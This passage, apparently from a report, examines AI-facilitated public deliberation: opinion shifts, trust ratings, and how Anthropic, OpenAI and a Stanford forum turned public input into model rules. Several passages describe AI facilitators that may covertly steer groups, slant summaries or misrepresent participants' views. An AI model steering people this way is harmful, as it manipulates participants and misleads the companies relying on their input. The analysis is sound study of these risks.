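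Transcripts provide more direct evidence. Goyal and colleagues analysed a 2021 event with 38 American colleges and universities, in which 617 people discussed eight proposals in 116 groups. Language models scored 6,232 statements for how far they supported the proposal (0 for opposition, 1 for neutral and 2 for support), how new their ideas were, and how well the speaker justified them. When a group's statements were on average half a point more supportive, its average support for the proposal, on the scale from 0 to 10, rose by about 0.8 points more.

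This could be conformity, since a group with many supportive statements also looks like a group with many supporters. Justification helps to separate the two explanations. The next table uses the study's estimates to work out how many points of opinion change went with one extra point of expressed support, at different levels of justification on a five-point scale:

| Average justification in the group | All participants | People who said nothing about the proposal |
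|---|---|---|
| One point below average | 1.13 | 0.28 |
| Average | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| One point above average | 2.07 | 2.10 |

The opinions of silent members followed the group's expressed support closely when speakers justified their views, and hardly at all when they didn't. Justification should have made little difference if people had only followed the majority. New ideas did not strengthen the link in this way, although Goyal and colleagues warn that this may be due to how they measured novelty.

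The model rated whether a statement was "justified" by whether it included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", so a misleading story could score as highly as an accurate one. The result is therefore better evidence that statements with this kind of support move people than that accurate statements do. The study's human check covered only the ratings of support, and all four raters agreed on just 15 of 40 statements.

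### Why these correlations don't prove cause

Opinion change can cause supportive statements as well as result from them. Someone whom the briefing persuaded before the discussion will speak in favour of the proposal and then report higher support in the final survey. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and looked at silent members to reduce it. Because the platform assigned people to groups at random, the silent members' private reactions to the briefing should be unrelated to the speakers'.

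But people aren't silent at random. In a supportive group, members who already agree may have nothing to add, while those who disagree speak up. The silent members would then show larger shifts towards the group's view even if nobody had influenced them.

Speakers who give examples may also be more confident or likeable, and those qualities, rather than the examples, might move listeners. The finding on justification (p = 0.021) may also be weaker than it looks, because the analysis treats 460 group-proposal pairs from 116 groups as separate observations. An experiment would give a clearer answer. The facilitator could ask speakers for an example in half the groups, chosen at random, and ask a neutral question such as "Would you like to add anything?" in the rest.

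Fishkin and Luskin reported in 2005 that the people who knew most by the end of a deliberative poll tended to change their opinions most. But Marina Lindell cites other research suggesting that people who know less change more. Both findings could be true if people who start out knowing little learn the most.

The correlation may still come from attention. People who listen carefully learn more facts and also notice more about what the organisers seem to want. In de Quidt and colleagues' representative sample, people who passed an attention check responded more strongly to the researchers' requests. People who learn more could therefore also change their opinions more, even if the facts persuaded nobody. People who know little may also have less settled opinions, which vary more from one survey to the next and are easier to sway.

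Organisers can test whether a fact changes opinions by choosing at random who learns it. Half the participants might watch a video about who can see recordings from AI glasses, while the other half watch one of the same length about battery life. If only the first video changes opinions on recording, the information in it is probably the reason. A slanted video could produce the same result, so both sides should approve the script.

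Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus or Diversity?*, tried to separate the effect of being given arguments from that of social comparison. Sixteen students in the Netherlands discussed two climate policies in groups of four, with a different AI for each policy. One AI summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. The other used profiles built from a survey of more than 12,000 people to identify which viewpoint was missing, then presented arguments and evidence for it. The AIs spoke after each of five rounds of discussion.

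With the AI that looked for common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. With the AI that supplied missing viewpoints, most groups became more moderate. Students also rated how far each AI had helped to balance the arguments and to reduce the pressure to fit in:

| | AI that looked for common ground | AI that supplied missing viewpoints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
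| Balancing the arguments | 3.98 | 5.17 | 1.19 |
| Reducing social comparison | 3.86 | 4.50 | 0.64 |

Xia and colleagues infer that the second AI worked mainly through arguments. This is plausible, but the students' ratings show that they noticed the AI presenting new arguments, not necessarily that those arguments changed their opinions. The changes in opinion could also be due to chance, since the study had only four groups and no formal statistical test of polarisation. The researchers call their findings descriptive rather than conclusive.

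A larger experiment could separate persuasion from conformity by varying what participants see. Some would see how the rest of their group had rated a proposal but not why. Others would see the group's arguments but not how many people held each view. The remaining participants would see both or neither. Persuasion would shift views even among people who saw only the arguments, and conformity even among those who saw only the ratings. But ratings can also serve as evidence, so a shift in response to them wouldn't prove that people only wanted to fit in.

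### Dividing up one shift

Suppose a city asks residents whether cafés should be allowed to ban AI glasses. On a scale from 0 to 10, average support rises from 5.0 to 6.6 among people who take part in the full event. The organisers also randomly assign other residents to reduced versions of the event. An unrelated polling firm runs the final survey for every version except the last.

| Version | Final average | Added by this step |
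|---|---|---|
| Surveys only | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Briefing | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| Briefing and discussion with timed turns | 6.1 | 0.3 |
| Briefing and discussion with an AI facilitator | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| The same, but the organisers run the final survey | 6.6 | 0.3 |

The surveys-only group rose by 0.2 points without attending any event. The 0.3 points in the last row depend on who asked the questions. The most likely explanation is a demand effect, in which participants give answers to please the organisers, though people may also have answered an unfamiliar firm less carefully. The other 1.1 points remained when the firm asked instead of the organisers.

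The briefing's 0.6 can't come from conformity to a small group, because the people in that version were never in one. It could still reflect a slanted choice of facts, and only a second briefing with a different emphasis would show how much that choice mattered.

The 0.3 from discussion could come from persuasion, conformity or both. Suppose another random group reads the briefing and the arguments from those discussions, without learning how many people held each view, and ends at 6.0. Arguments alone then account for 0.2 of the 0.3. The remaining 0.1 might come from conformity or from the chance to ask questions and get answers.

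What produced the facilitator's 0.2 is also unclear. The facilitator may have raised an argument that the groups had missed, or repeated one person's view until it seemed popular. Comparing transcripts would suggest which is more likely, but wouldn't settle it.

| Part of the shift | Points | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Would have happened anyway | 0.2 | Whether news or the first survey caused it |
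| Depends on who asks | 0.3 | Whether people wanted to please the organisers |
| Briefing | 0.6 | Whether the choice of facts was fair |
| Arguments in the discussion | 0.2 | Whether the arguments were sound and balanced |
| Rest of the discussion | 0.1 | Conformity or useful exchange |
| AI facilitator | 0.2 | Help or steering |

The division also depends on the order of the steps. The facilitator might have added 0.4 points in groups that hadn't read the briefing, because those groups would have had more arguments left to discover. Each figure is therefore the amount a step added to the earlier ones, rather than a fixed share for that cause.

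Few organisers could recruit enough people to measure all this. If answers have a standard deviation of 3 points, estimating a single step to within 0.2 points takes about 1,700 people in each version, and more once the analysis accounts for group members influencing one another. An organiser with 600 participants could still randomly assign half to answer the unrelated firm and half to answer the organisers. The margin of error on that comparison would be about half a point, which is small enough to rule out a large demand effect but not one of 0.3 points.

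## Whether participants' trust is a sign of a fair process

Few organisers can afford the experiments needed to separate the causes of a shift in opinion, but nearly all can ask participants whether they trusted the event. The answers are usually favourable, but they are hard to interpret because people can be wrong about whether a process was fair, and because "trust" can mean several things.

### Trust in what?

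A participant can trust the process but not its sponsor, or trust the AI facilitator while worrying about AI in general, so each kind of trust needs its own survey question.

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, measured trust in the process by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "I trust the legitimacy of the votes that came of this process". To gauge trust in an AI facilitator, organisers can ask participants whether it was impartial or tried to influence the group. Trust in the sponsor is mostly about what happens afterwards, so organisers can ask whether participants expect it to report the results honestly and act on them. For AI in general, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, asked Germans how far they saw benefits and risks in five areas, including the economy and election campaigns.

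People's trust in one thing often affects their trust in another. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI barely changed people's trust in government AI projects. Their existing trust in government or in AI, and their worries about privacy, predicted their answers better. Organisers should therefore ask participants how much they trust the sponsor and AI both before and after the event. If the only people who trust the process are those who already trusted the sponsor, the process itself probably did little to create that trust.

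### Feeling heard and having influence

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker developed the theory of procedural fairness in the 1970s, from research on legal disputes. According to the theory, people care about how a decision is made as well as what they get from it. They are more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they could put their case and felt heard. Political scientists call it losers' consent when people on the losing side of a vote still regard the result as legitimate. Any deliberation that leads to rules needs some losers' consent. For example, no rule on AI glasses will please both the wearer and the person who doesn't want to be filmed.

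Thibaut and Walker distinguished control over presenting one's case from control over the decision. A process can let participants present their case at length without giving them any control over the decision. If a resident spends 45 minutes telling a friendly AI interviewer why cafés should ban the glasses, and nobody ever reads the transcript, she may well feel heard even though she has had no influence. Another resident might feel ignored because he never finds out that the one sentence he sent in changed the wording of the rule.

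People may even prefer the less equal of two procedures. In early tests of the Stanford platform, Gelauff and colleagues found that people preferred a speaking queue they could see to a weighted one that was slightly more equitable but harder to follow. The visible queue has a good argument in its favor, since participants can check it themselves. But a designer who considered only participants' approval would have chosen it even if it had been much less equal.

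### An experiment in which everyone lost

Fulay and colleagues tested losers' consent with 181 Americans, who voted on three proposals about work, including one to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. About half had previously spoken to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on the topics. Separately, about half of the participants saw a display that placed the interviewees on a scale from opposition to support, and could listen to clips of them explaining their experiences. The researchers then told every participant that the vote had gone against them.

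The table shows the effect of each feature on its own, in standard deviations, compared with having neither:

| Measure | AI interview | Display of other people's views |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 0.51 | 0.29 (not significant) |
| Trust in the process | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.71 |
| Understanding how decisions came about | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.77 |
| Willingness to abide by the decisions | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.34 (not significant) |

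The interview raised agreement with "I felt heard during this process" by about two points on a seven-point scale, but it had no detectable effect on whether people trusted the process or accepted its decisions. It also had no detectable effect on whether they thought the proposals reflected their opinions, though Fulay and colleagues suspect they worded that question badly. People who did the interview reported learning more about the topics, although the interviewer had only asked them about themselves.

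The result for the display is more troubling, because it increased people's trust in the votes and their sense of understanding them even though the researchers had fixed every outcome in advance. The researchers also chose which interviewees to display so that the crowd matched the announced result. Supporters of the $30 wage saw a crowd whose average predicted support was 41%, while opponents saw one with 63%. The clips showed real people, but not a representative selection. This was a reasonable way to study how people react to losing, but it also shows that participants can become more confident that they understand a decision when the explanation they see is false.

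In follow-up interviews, some participants rightly questioned whether the vote percentages were real. One correctly decided that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording among them.

The display raised trust by 0.71 among people who hadn't done the interview, but by only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested and took defeat harder. If so, an organiser who invites people to speak at length and then overrules them may lose some of the goodwill that openness would otherwise bring.

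The evidence on the interview is weaker than the evidence on the display. Fulay and colleagues describe the whole experiment as randomised, but they invited the interviewees back a week later and recruited new people for the groups without an interview. Those who came back may have been more committed from the start. The experiment also had no winners, so it can't show whether either feature narrowed the gap in trust between winners and losers.

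### The people who stay away

Trust ratings come only from people who agreed to take part, and the use of AI affects who agrees. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people chosen to represent German adults. Each read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or choosing a balanced group of participants. The researchers randomly attributed three tasks to AI and three to human moderators.

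When people did the task, 47.4% of answers showed an interest in taking part, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. The share who expected a good discussion fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. This second measure combined five statements, including "I trust this process" and one about whether people like the respondent would struggle to get their voices heard. Respondents particularly disliked AI summarising contributions or organising arguments, the jobs that researchers most want to give it. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people were about as happy for AI to check facts as for a human to.

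The reluctance was mostly about AI, since attitudes to technology in general made no detectable difference. Attributing a task to AI lowered interest by an average of 0.30 points on a seven-point scale. The estimated drop was about 0.47 points for people whose perception of AI's risks was one standard deviation above average, and about 0.13 for those one standard deviation below. Of the 761 people who had no interest in at least one of the AI versions, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

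These were reactions to a description, and people may like AI more once they have used it. Participants in Google DeepMind's charity experiments preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, even though it seems to have shifted their donations. Reactions to a description still matter, though, because people use one to decide whether to sign up.

An event's trust ratings can be inflated if people who distrust AI decline to take part. Suppose 47 people would join a deliberation with human moderators, but only 40 of them would join one with AI. If the 40 would rate either event 8 out of 10 and the other seven would rate either one 4, the average rating would be 7.4 with human moderators and 8.0 with AI, even though nobody would rate the AI event higher. Organisers should tell people about the AI when they invite them, record how many then decline, and ask a sample of those people why. Hiding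 the AI until the event begins would improve turnout, but it would give participants a good reason to distrust everything else about the event.

### The Finnish experiment of spring 2026

An experiment at the University of Turku in Finland could show how using AI in a real deliberation affects participants' trust. In April 2026, 470 students met online in 86 small groups to recommend rules for using AI in their studies. Kulha, Leino and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* that each group had a trained human facilitator and about two hours to write three recommendations. A language model helped with the recommendations. Trust is one of the outcomes in the experiment, which separately varied whether students used AI to learn about the topic and whether they used it to combine their viewpoints (Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, *How AI Affects Deliberative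 Processes and Their Outcomes?*).

The researchers have so far published only averages for all the students. On a scale from 0 to 10, students gave 9.0 for having enough opportunity to express their opinions, 9.4 for the facilitator's impartiality and 8.4 for the fairness of the drafting. These averages combine groups that used AI in different ways, so readers can't tell from them whether AI raised or lowered any of the ratings. The 9.4 is for human facilitators, so it isn't evidence of trust in an AI facilitator.

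The students gave a rating of 7.8 when asked whether the results would influence the university's decisions. This rating measures trust in the sponsor, and unlike the other ratings, it is a prediction that anyone can check. The groups' 258 recommendations are on record, and the university was due to update its AI guidelines in 2026. If the university ignored most of these recommendations when it wrote the new guidelines, the students' trust would have been misplaced, however fair the discussions were.

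Who chose to take part also matters here. The university invited all of its roughly 16,000 degree students, and 680 volunteered. Most participants gave the €80 payment as one of their reasons, so the money may have brought in some who would otherwise have stayed away.

### Reading the ratings from the AI glasses forum

After the forum on AI glasses, 20% of the American participants agreed that the platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions", and more than 90% agreed that it gave everyone the opportunity to take part. If the same people answered both questions, these groups must overlap by at least ten percentage points. So at least half of those who sensed an attempt to influence the group also thought that everyone had the opportunity to take part. Both can be true, because a platform can share out turns fairly and still push the discussion one way.

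The 20% is about 64 people, who may have had different reasons for their answer. Some may have received one of the platform's private prompts to raise a neglected argument. They would have been right that the platform was designed to influence the discussion, though the aim was to broaden it. Others may distrust any software that Meta pays for, or tend to agree with any survey statement. The question also covers only what the platform "tried" to do, which leaves out unintended steering.

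The other 80% may also have been influenced without noticing it. In the experiments on slanted chatbots, almost half of the users failed to recognise the bias. Each participant also sees only one group, so if the platform had nudged all the groups slightly in the same direction, no participant could have noticed the pattern.

The 90% figure measures whether participants thought everyone had a chance to take part. Someone who spoke once for 45 seconds could honestly agree, even if two others did most of the talking and nobody discussed her point. The rating may still be useful, since a low score would have been a clear warning that something had gone wrong.

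The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab could learn more by breaking down the 20%. If the 64 people were concentrated in a few groups, someone should read those groups' transcripts first. If most had received prompts, the wording of the prompts would be the likely cause. If most already disliked AI, the figure would reflect their attitudes more than the platform. A comparison with human moderators would also help, because nobody knows how many participants would have said the same of a human moderator.

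### What to collect alongside satisfaction scores

Someone judging the process needs records of what happened as well as opinions about it. The first such record is each person's share of the speaking time. The Stanford platform already logs the prompts it sends, what follows them and the length of every turn, so calculating the shares takes almost no extra work. Organisers should report them by participants' initial opinions as well as by gender and education. Equal shares aren't always the goal, since a blind participant may have more to say about glasses that describe the wearer's surroundings. But if opponents of a proposal consistently get less time than supporters, the organisers should have to explain why.

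The second is uptake, meaning how many of a person's points survive into the next stage:

uptake = points that appear in the summary, statement or questions to experts ÷ points the person raised

Two people who don't know which side a speaker was on can mark the points in a sample of transcripts. If software's markings agree with theirs, it could then mark the rest. The Living Library's *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* presents a related method that uses language models to map the suggestions made in an assembly and reconstruct how each delegate's perspective changed. On the Stanford platform, which avoids summaries, the most useful measure would be whose questions reached the experts.

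These invented figures for a deliberation with an AI facilitator show what satisfaction scores can miss:

| | Supporters of strict rules | Opponents of strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 50% | 50% |
| Share of speaking time | 51% | 49% |
| Points raised | 80 | 80 |
| Points in the facilitator's summaries | 56 (70%) | 28 (35%) |
| "I felt heard" (0 to 10) | 8.9 | 8.7 |

Both sides had equal time and felt almost equally heard, but the facilitator relayed twice as many points from supporters as from opponents. This could be fair if, for example, opponents raised more points that had little to do with the proposal, so anyone judging the process would want to read the points the facilitator left out.

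The third record is the direction in which people's views moved. Suppose 45% of these participants ended up more favourable to strict rules, 15% less favourable and 40% unchanged. The lopsided summaries would be a plausible cause. They would be a more likely one if the groups with the most one-sided summaries had moved furthest, although persuasive supporters in those groups could produce the same pattern. Randomly assigning facilitators with different instructions would help to separate the two explanations.

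Trust ratings are worth collecting, but organisers should report them separately for people who disagreed with the final result, and ask again once the sponsor has announced its decision. They can also test whether their questions detect unfairness by running a pilot that deliberately gives some groups a slanted facilitator. If those groups rate their facilitator's impartiality as highly as the other groups rate theirs, a high score at the real event is no evidence that the facilitator was fair.

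## Turning the results into rules for AI systems

Even a well-run deliberation affects an AI system only once someone turns the participants' answers into model instructions or product decisions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats collective control of AI as a question of who takes part at which stage, which decisions are open to them, and how their input affects those decisions. Companies have handled these choices very differently.

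### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into technology, trained a model on principles from the public. They used constitutional AI, a method in which developers write down principles for a model to follow. During training, a grader model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and the main model learns to produce responses like the ones picked.

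*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults supplied the principles. They used Polis, a platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but had no small-group discussions or expert sessions. The process was closer to a vote in which people could also write the options, though Anthropic calls it online deliberation.

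According to Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements and kept 275, about a quarter of them. Many of the others were duplicates or nonsense, but some were substantive. For example, the moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a model's principles can't give it the ability to report anything. That made sense for a chatbot in 2023, but many of today's agents can send messages, so the same statement would now raise a policy question.

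Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement for agreement across both:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in both groups. A statement that 95% of one group and 70% of the other agreed with would score 0.665 and be excluded. This cut-off depended on the length of Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had the same number of ideas, rather than deciding how much agreement a rule should require.

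Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". One merged principle draws on the sentence "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Anthropic lists this among the public's statements, but Huang and colleagues give it as an example of the 21 "seed" statements that the organisers wrote to start the vote. The participants evidently agreed with it, so including it didn't override their views, but part of the public constitution appears to be text that the organisers wrote and the public approved.

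The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, and the two did equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. These differences fit the public's emphasis on objectivity, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. They also trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic now thinks was probably a mistake, because few of those prompts may have been relevant to some of the public's principles.

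Both were research models, and Claude continued to use Anthropic's principles. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and external reviewers. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri objects that the document doesn't mention the 2023 experiment and uses none of its lessons.

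The second half of that complaint is hard to establish. The public had asked for impartiality, and the new constitution includes the principle that Claude should draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal rigour, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. But the company may have reached this view on its own, so the agreement doesn't show that the public had a say.

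Anthropic's more recent consultations have been with invited experts. In 2026 it held dialogues with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it hopes "might inform" the constitution. One conversation led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. With this option, Claude misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests. The experts influenced the research with an idea the company found useful, but they had no authority over any rule.

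### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. Participants worked alone and did not review the Spec.

OpenAI filtered participants' input by choosing the prompts and generating the responses beforehand, and by interpreting the rankings afterwards. To find disagreements, it had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% doesn't directly measure support for the Spec because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already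 learned from data on human preferences, so it might have matched participants' choices even where the Spec gave little guidance.

The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a researcher read the participants' answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the written explanations supported them. In the other, a model proposed the changes and tested whether they would bring its own rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher inferred, as the automated method did not, that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read the answers of a million people.

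OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected others. *Positive Alignment* (2026) reports that the company rejected proposals on custom political content and erotica because of the risks. There is a good case for such a review, because someone who judges a single reply has no reason to consider whether allowing replies like it would let a campaign manipulate thousands of voters.

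OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals. A woman who ranked a blunt answer first because it was short could have had her ranking counted towards a rule in favour of bluntness. OpenAI concedes that it may have misread people's intentions, and that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough. Still, it promised to put the adopted changes into a document that governs its products, which the 2023 experiment did not achieve. The announcement came before the changes took effect, so it couldn't show whether they altered the models' behaviour.

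A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), makes more of the participants' reasoning public by releasing about 15,000 criteria that they rated or wrote for 986 prompts. The full version includes criteria that conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants on average gave positive ratings both to avoiding religious commentary and to including relevant Islamic context, but the shorter version includes neither criterion.

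The scoring formula for the full version also involves a choice about whose views count, because it multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A rating of 10 from one person therefore counts as much as an average of 5 from 16 people. Because the data are public, anyone can try a different formula. Hitzig and colleagues present the scores as a way to diagnose models and do not treat a higher score as always better. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

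### The Industry-Wide Forum

In November 2025, 503 people took part in Stanford's forum on AI agents, which was a deliberative poll. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were involved.

Participants in this format rate ready-made proposals, so nobody has to reword their views afterwards, and most of the filtering happens beforehand. According to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, academics and groups including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology vetted the briefing, and some of the vetters also served as experts. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Collective Intelligence Project describes itself as one of the forum's conveners, so at least one vetter was not an outsider.

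Participants supported agents that adapt to a user's culture, but preferred that agents ask about norms rather than assume them. The announcement quotes company executives on the value of the findings but doesn't mention any product changes. Cohere's chief AI officer said the findings underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already priorities for the company. After Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, Jennifer Broxmeyer similarly wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the company's teams had been reviewing that forum's findings to help plan future work.

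An earlier announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, listed the forum's aims as better "product market fit", trust and legitimacy with users, and stronger relations within the industry to support common standards. A company could make progress on all of these without adopting a rule it would otherwise have rejected.

The finding about final approval by the user is specific enough for outsiders to check whether companies act on it. A researcher could give each company's agent the same purchase to make and record whether it asks before paying. Before the next forum, which Stanford planned for 2026 with more companies, each sponsor could name a decision that the results would inform.

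*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that major AI companies have explored democratic governance of alignment but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted it. OpenAI's changes to the Model Spec are a partial exception.

### Does steering undermine legitimacy?

The more a company relies on a deliberation to justify a rule, the more it matters whether the process steered participants. The argument that steering undermines legitimacy has four premises:

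1. A rule is legitimate if people, including those who disagree with it, have good reason to accept it because of how it came about.
2. A public deliberation provides such a reason when its result depends on the participants' own judgement of facts and arguments.
3. Steering makes the result depend partly on something else, such as a facilitator's habit of repeating one proposal.
4. If the result would have been different without the steering, the losing side no longer has that reason to accept it.

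It follows that steering undermines the legitimacy of any rule whose adoption depended on it.

The first premise leaves out other reasons for accepting a rule. A rule against helping people build bombs is acceptable because it prevents deaths, whoever wrote it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, also defines legitimacy differently, as a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that it is rightful. By that definition, undiscovered steering does not damage legitimacy, and the misleading display in Fulay and colleagues' experiment would have added to it by making people trust votes with predetermined results. The definition helps predict whether people will comply with a rule, but anyone judging the process also needs to know whether those people's belief is justified.

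The second premise sets a high standard, and elections don't always meet it. Voters rely on slogans and habit, and most people still accept the winner. But everyone can vote in an election, whereas in a deliberation a few hundred people act on behalf of everyone else. The usual justification is that they have considered the issue more carefully than the public could. That justification fails if their answers came from a feature of the process rather than from careful consideration.

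The fourth premise applies better to accidental steering than to deliberate manipulation. An official who adds fake ballots for a candidate who would have won anyway still discredits the election. Similarly, an organiser who knowingly slants a briefing can't excuse it by pointing to a large majority.

### Replies to the argument

Every process influences people, as defenders of these events can point out, but some influences are more acceptable than others. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, accept that whoever designs a participatory process makes value choices that no public has authorised. An earlier process couldn't solve the problem, because somebody would have had to design that one too. A demand for a process free of influence therefore can't be met, but organisers can still distinguish between influences. A time limit on speaking is visible and applies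 to both sides. When a facilitator leaves out one side's points, the omission is hard to notice and favours the other side. Organisers can ask supporters and opponents whether they would accept a feature before anyone knows which side it helps.

Another reply is that rules written by a company involve even less public input. That is a strong reason to hold deliberations, since even a slightly steered deliberation can raise objections that the company's staff missed. But a company that writes its own rules takes responsibility for them. If it says that the public chose a rule, it tells users who dislike the rule that people like them wanted it, which may be untrue if the deliberation was steered.

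Steering matters more when participants have more power. Beltoft and colleagues use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which runs from events staged to justify existing decisions, through consultation, to real control. They ask organisers to say where on the ladder their process belongs. Anthropic, OpenAI and the forum's sponsors kept the final decision, so their projects were consultations. Steering in a consultation produces misleading advice, which is less serious than a distorted binding vote.

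A third reply distinguishes hidden influence from influence that organisers disclose and others can contest. If a company publishes its facilitator's instructions and lets opponents challenge the result before the rule takes effect, those opponents may have reason to accept a rule that survives. Telling participants about the influence is not enough, because warnings did little to protect people from slanted autocomplete suggestions. Disclosure mainly helps outsiders, and only if somebody can act on what they find. Abiri calls for an impartial reviewer, a published timetable, and remedies that can change the rule as well as the individual outcome.

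The replies limit the scope of the argument but don't refute it. If hidden steering changes a result, a company shouldn't claim the public's authority for a rule based on that result, though it can still learn from what participants said.

### Losing control over one's own views

Some critics would object to an automated process even if it didn't change anyone's opinion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that people lose their autonomy in a deliberation if they can't contest how it represents their views. It also cites Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who argue that opaque automation removes political choices from public argument.

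Suppose a blind participant supports automatic recording because it helps her to recognise people, but an AI summary counts her among those who want convenience. Overall support for recording stays the same, so no survey would detect the error. But the company might drop the feature as a luxury, using her misreported view as part of its justification.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes linking each clause of a group statement to the contributions behind it. To estimate whether a contribution affected a clause, software would regenerate the clause without it. Participants could challenge up to three clauses per round, or more if their views were under-represented, and people would have to approve the final text.

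This design is untested and would take a lot of work. If 500 participants used all their challenges, reviewers would have 1,500 to check in a round. At five minutes each, that is 125 hours. An easier first step would be to show participants how the organisers had classified their main point and let them correct it.

### The case for publicly adopted constitutions

Abiri would go further and take the final decision away from companies. He argues that when a company publishes a constitution, people learn what it intends but gain no authority over it. Under his proposal, a public body would adopt the rules for a model, publish its reasons, and revise the rules through public procedures. The body could be a legislature or a regulator, depending on which one people already recognise as able to make such rules.

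Public deliberation could help write these constitutions, but Abiri sets three conditions. The participants must credibly represent the public, the materials and proceedings must be open to review, and the institution must either adopt the recommendations or justify departing from them. Otherwise, consultation becomes a formality and risks what he calls "legitimacy-washing". The company projects described here would fail the last condition, because none of the sponsors was required to respond to each recommendation.

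Governments have their own interests, however, and official procedures can make bad rules look respectable. Abiri himself cites research in China in which legal form alone made policies, including online censorship, seem more legitimate. McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of AI constitutions conflicts with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Landemore and Tang (2026) propose in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, help set the pace of AI development. Even an independent assembly would need a briefing and facilitators, which could steer its members. Steered results are also harder to undo if they are binding.

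A constitution can limit the damage by recording disagreement. Beltoft and colleagues would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, meaning deliberately left open. A contested provision would include both the majority's and the minority's versions, and the same body would draft both so that the minority's wasn't written less well. In the 2023 experiment, one statement put the common good before individual rights and another put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough agreement across the groups, so the public constitution left both out. Under the proposed system, the constitution could have recorded the dispute, and later readers could have checked whether the same people kept losing.

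When Beltoft and colleagues simulated their process, the constitution stayed stable with half the citizens acting in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the committee that decided on changes acted in good faith. This is encouraging about sabotage, but a slanted facilitator would influence people acting in good faith.

### Which rules would survive a five-point shift?

Organisers rarely know exactly how much a facilitator influenced opinion, but they can check which results depend on that influence. Suppose 500 people deliberate about AI agents, and a rule passes if at least 50% support it. A pilot suggests that facilitation raised support by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of 4. The check should allow for a shift of 5 points, because a shift that large is within the pilot's margin of error. To be cautious, the table allows for a shift in either direction. All the numbers are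 invented.

| Proposed rule | Support after the event | Possible support without the shift | Result at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must ask before paying | 78% | 73% to 83% | Passes either way |
| Agents must keep a log that users can read | 61% | 56% to 66% | Passes either way |
| Agents may guess a user's cultural norms | 53% | 48% to 58% | Passed, but could flip |
| Agents may book medical appointments unasked | 48% | 43% to 53% | Failed, but could flip |
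| Agents may invest money without approval | 24% | 19% to 29% | Fails either way |

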